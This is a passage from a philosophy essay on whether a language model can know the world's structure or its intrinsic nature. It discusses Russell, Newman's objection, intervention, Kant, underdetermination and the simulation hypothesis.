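Chalmers also imagines a being that can think but has never sensed anything. He argues that it could do arithmetic, wonder what causes its thoughts, and form hypotheses about quantities that obey certain laws. It would know or guess at the world's structure without knowing what red is like. A language model, if it can think, has an advantage over this being because it receives words, which can connect it to particular people and things.

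The philosopher Bertrand Russell thought humans were in a similar position regarding everything they don't perceive. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), he argued that science reveals only the structure of such things. For example, people who hear notes of different pitch can infer that the causes of what they hear form a series, but not what those causes are like in themselves.

Two sets of things have the same structure if their members can be paired so that a relation holds between members of one set exactly when a matching relation holds between their partners. *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (Newman, 1928) gives the example of a group of people and a map with a dot for each person and a line joining the dots of any two people who know each other. The map has the same structure as the group, although dots are nothing like people.

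Newman, a mathematician, objected that structure alone says almost nothing. Suppose a theory about three unperceived things claims only that some relation *R* holds from the first to the second and from the second to the third, and between no other pair:

*R* = {(*a*, *b*), (*b*, *c*)}

A spoon, a coin and a pebble form nine ordered pairs, counting each object paired with itself. On Russell's definition, any set of these pairs is a relation, so there are 2⁹, or 512, relations among the three objects. Six of them have the required structure, one for each order in which the objects can form a chain. The theory is therefore true of these three objects, and of any other three. Demopoulos and Friedman conclude in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter* that if we know only structure, the number of things is all that remains to be discovered.

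If someone sticks the labels 1, 2 and 3 on the objects, "has a label one lower than" is a real relation with exactly this structure, even if a list of pairs is not a real relation. A physicist obviously has a different relation in mind. But to exclude the one based on labels, the physicist must know something about the intended relation besides its structure, and Russell had said that nobody does.

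Russell conceded in a letter to Newman that his claims about structure were "either false or trivial". He said he had always assumed that events people perceive could overlap in space and time with events they don't. Since people can perceive overlap, they know what this relation is and can use it to describe the structure of the rest of the world. Newman had already considered a similar remedy. He warned that an idea of nearness drawn from perception would have to be extended to the insides of atoms, and that anyone who allowed this one exception would have to explain why there couldn't be others.

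*A Relational Response to Newman's Objection to Russell's Causal Theory of Perception* (2013) extends the objection to every theory that explains perception by the causes of experience. It favours the view that perceiving relates people to the objects themselves. If so, perception gives humans a link to the world that a model does not get just by reading numbers.

Intervention may provide another link. Suppose the three unperceived things are components in a sealed box, and a connected model can set each one and read the other two. Setting the first changes the other two, but if the model holds the second fixed, the third stays the same. Setting the second changes the third, and setting a later component never changes an earlier one. The relation is then "directly affects", which does not hold between the spoon and the coin, whatever their labels.

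Newman could ask how the model knows what "affects" means if it receives only a pattern of readings. But Chalmers includes cause among the concepts that a being without senses could have. In any case, the components do affect one another, and the model's commands are among the causes. If being about something depends partly on such causal connections, intervention can provide what a pattern alone lacks. Intervention also reaches inside the box, where nobody perceives anything overlapping. A closed model is connected to things only through other people's words.

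### What things are like in themselves

Structural realism is the view that successful theories get the world's structure right even if they are wrong about what the world contains. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007), the philosopher John Worrall proposed it in 1989 to explain why science works so well even though scientists have abandoned many successful theories. In the nineteenth century, physicists stopped explaining light as vibrations in a solid ether and began explaining it by an electromagnetic field, but they kept much of the mathematics. Even the phlogiston theory correctly treated burning and breathing as the same kind of process, and the smelting of ore as the reverse.

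Interventions can show what a component does without showing what it is like apart from that. The philosophers Rae Langton and David Lewis argued that science can't reveal this inner nature. An instrument responds only to what a thing does to it, so the limit applies equally to a chemist and a model connected to instruments. Jackson considered the possibility that there may be no inner nature to miss, but thought this left a mystery about what stands in the relations that experiments reveal.

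Russell made an exception for people's own experiences. He thought people know both the qualities and the structure of these. The exception would apply to a model only if it has experiences.

Kant drew a broader limit in the eighteenth century. He held that people perceive everything in space and time and understand it using concepts such as cause. In his view, space, time and these concepts belong to the human way of knowing, so people can know things as they appear to humans but not as they are in themselves. Experiments record what happened, where, when and why, all of which falls within appearances, and a more powerful microscope only shows more appearances. The mathematician Henri Poincaré later softened this limit by suggesting that people can know how things in themselves are related.

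Kant left open whether every possible thinker perceives things as humans do. A text-trained model receives tokens in order, but not in space. Chalmers suggests that a being without senses could have a mathematical idea of space but lack something that humans get from perceiving it. Kant's limit would still apply to a model that knows things differently from humans, because the model would know them only through their effects on a sensor or on the people who wrote about them.

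### Rival theories that fit every result

Any finite set of results fits more than one theory. Suppose the length of a metal rod at 0, 50 and 100 degrees fits a straight line, *L* = *f*(*T*). The same three measurements also fit

*L* = *f*(*T*) + *kT*(*T* − 50)(*T* − 100)

for any number *k*, because the added term is zero at all three temperatures. An exact measurement at 75 degrees that falls on the line rules out every value of *k* except zero. Someone could then add another factor, (*T* − 75), and have a new set of rivals. It is reasonable to prefer the straight line because it is simpler, but the measurements alone do not require it.

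In other cases, no further measurement would help. According to Newton's mechanics, the whole universe could be at rest or drifting through space at a constant velocity *u*. Every object's velocity would differ by *u* between the two cases, but the difference between any two objects' velocities would be the same, since (*v*₁ + *u*) − (*v*₂ + *u*) = *v*₁ − *v*₂. Accelerations and forces would also be the same. Pushing an object would therefore give the same result in both cases, whereas powering one lamp can show whether it controls another lamp.

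Physicists later dropped the idea of absolute rest, so perhaps the rivals never disagreed about anything real. Another common answer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that such doubts are no more worrying than doubts about whether other people have minds. Van Fraassen would stay agnostic, as he does about atoms.

The philosopher Kyle Stanford raises the more practical problem that scientists have often accepted their best theory because nobody had yet thought of the one that would replace it. Experimental results can't lead anyone to choose a theory that nobody has considered. Models might do better than people because they can combine ideas from many fields. But they might also overlook the same possibilities people do, as they seem to with the blicket machine's "all needed" rule.

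### Experiments inside a perfect simulation

An extreme case of rival theories fitting every result is the hypothesis that the world is a perfect computer simulation. Its inhabitants might drop a stone, fire a laser or build a particle accelerator, but the program would calculate the same results that an unsimulated world would produce. If *e* is any such result, *S* is the simulation hypothesis and *N* is its denial, then

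*P*(*S* | *e*) / *P*(*N* | *e*) = [*P*(*e* | *S*) / *P*(*e* | *N*)] × [*P*(*S*) / *P*(*N*)]

The result is equally likely either way, so the first ratio on the right is 1, and the inhabitants should give the simulation the same odds after the experiment as before. Intervening doesn't help, because the program also calculates the effects of interventions. Unlike the drone game's software, a perfect simulation would also leak no clues.

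The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that if civilisations tend to create huge numbers of simulated people, then most people like us are simulated, and we probably are too. The alternatives are that most civilisations die out before they can create simulated people or choose not to. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith suspects that computers cannot be conscious, in which case conscious simulated people would be impossible. Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, replies that even small probabilities leave something to worry about. If there is a 10 per cent chance that conscious simulated people are possible, and an independent 10 per cent chance that others would create many of them, there is a 1 per cent chance that most humanlike beings are simulated.

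A sceptic can argue that people know hardly anything about the world, because nobody can rule out a perfect simulation and most beliefs about the world would be false in one. Chalmers agrees that nobody can rule out a simulation, but argues in *The Matrix as Metaphysics* that even a brain kept in a vat and fed simulated signals has largely correct beliefs about its world, at least if it has always been there. On his view, a simulated stone is a real stone made of computation. People inside the simulation would be wrong, or ignorant, about what stones are ultimately made of, but they could still know that stones fall and that salt dissolves in water.

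This reply depends on more than a matching pattern, since Newman showed that those are easy to find. Chalmers stresses that parts of the computer really affect other parts, so the simulation also contains causes and effects.

Hanley (2016) argues that this view fails to defeat scepticism because of what ordinary words for kinds of things mean. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel raises the possibility of a simulation containing only one city, whose inhabitants would be wrong about much of what they cared about outside it. Chalmers replies that giving them detailed memories of other places, and video calls with people there, would probably require simulating those places too. He aims to show that people need not be wrong about almost everything, without claiming to rule out every deception.

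Neither a human nor a model could detect a perfect simulation by experiment. But a model connected to the world only through a light sensor is much easier than a human to deceive with an imperfect simulation, because a program would only have to return a reading such as "78 per cent" at the right moment.

Chalmers's reply would not make the model right in this case. The model has not spent its whole existence in the simulation, because it learned the word "powder" from people who had handled real powders. If it writes that the powder in the beaker has dissolved when there is no beaker, the sentence is false.
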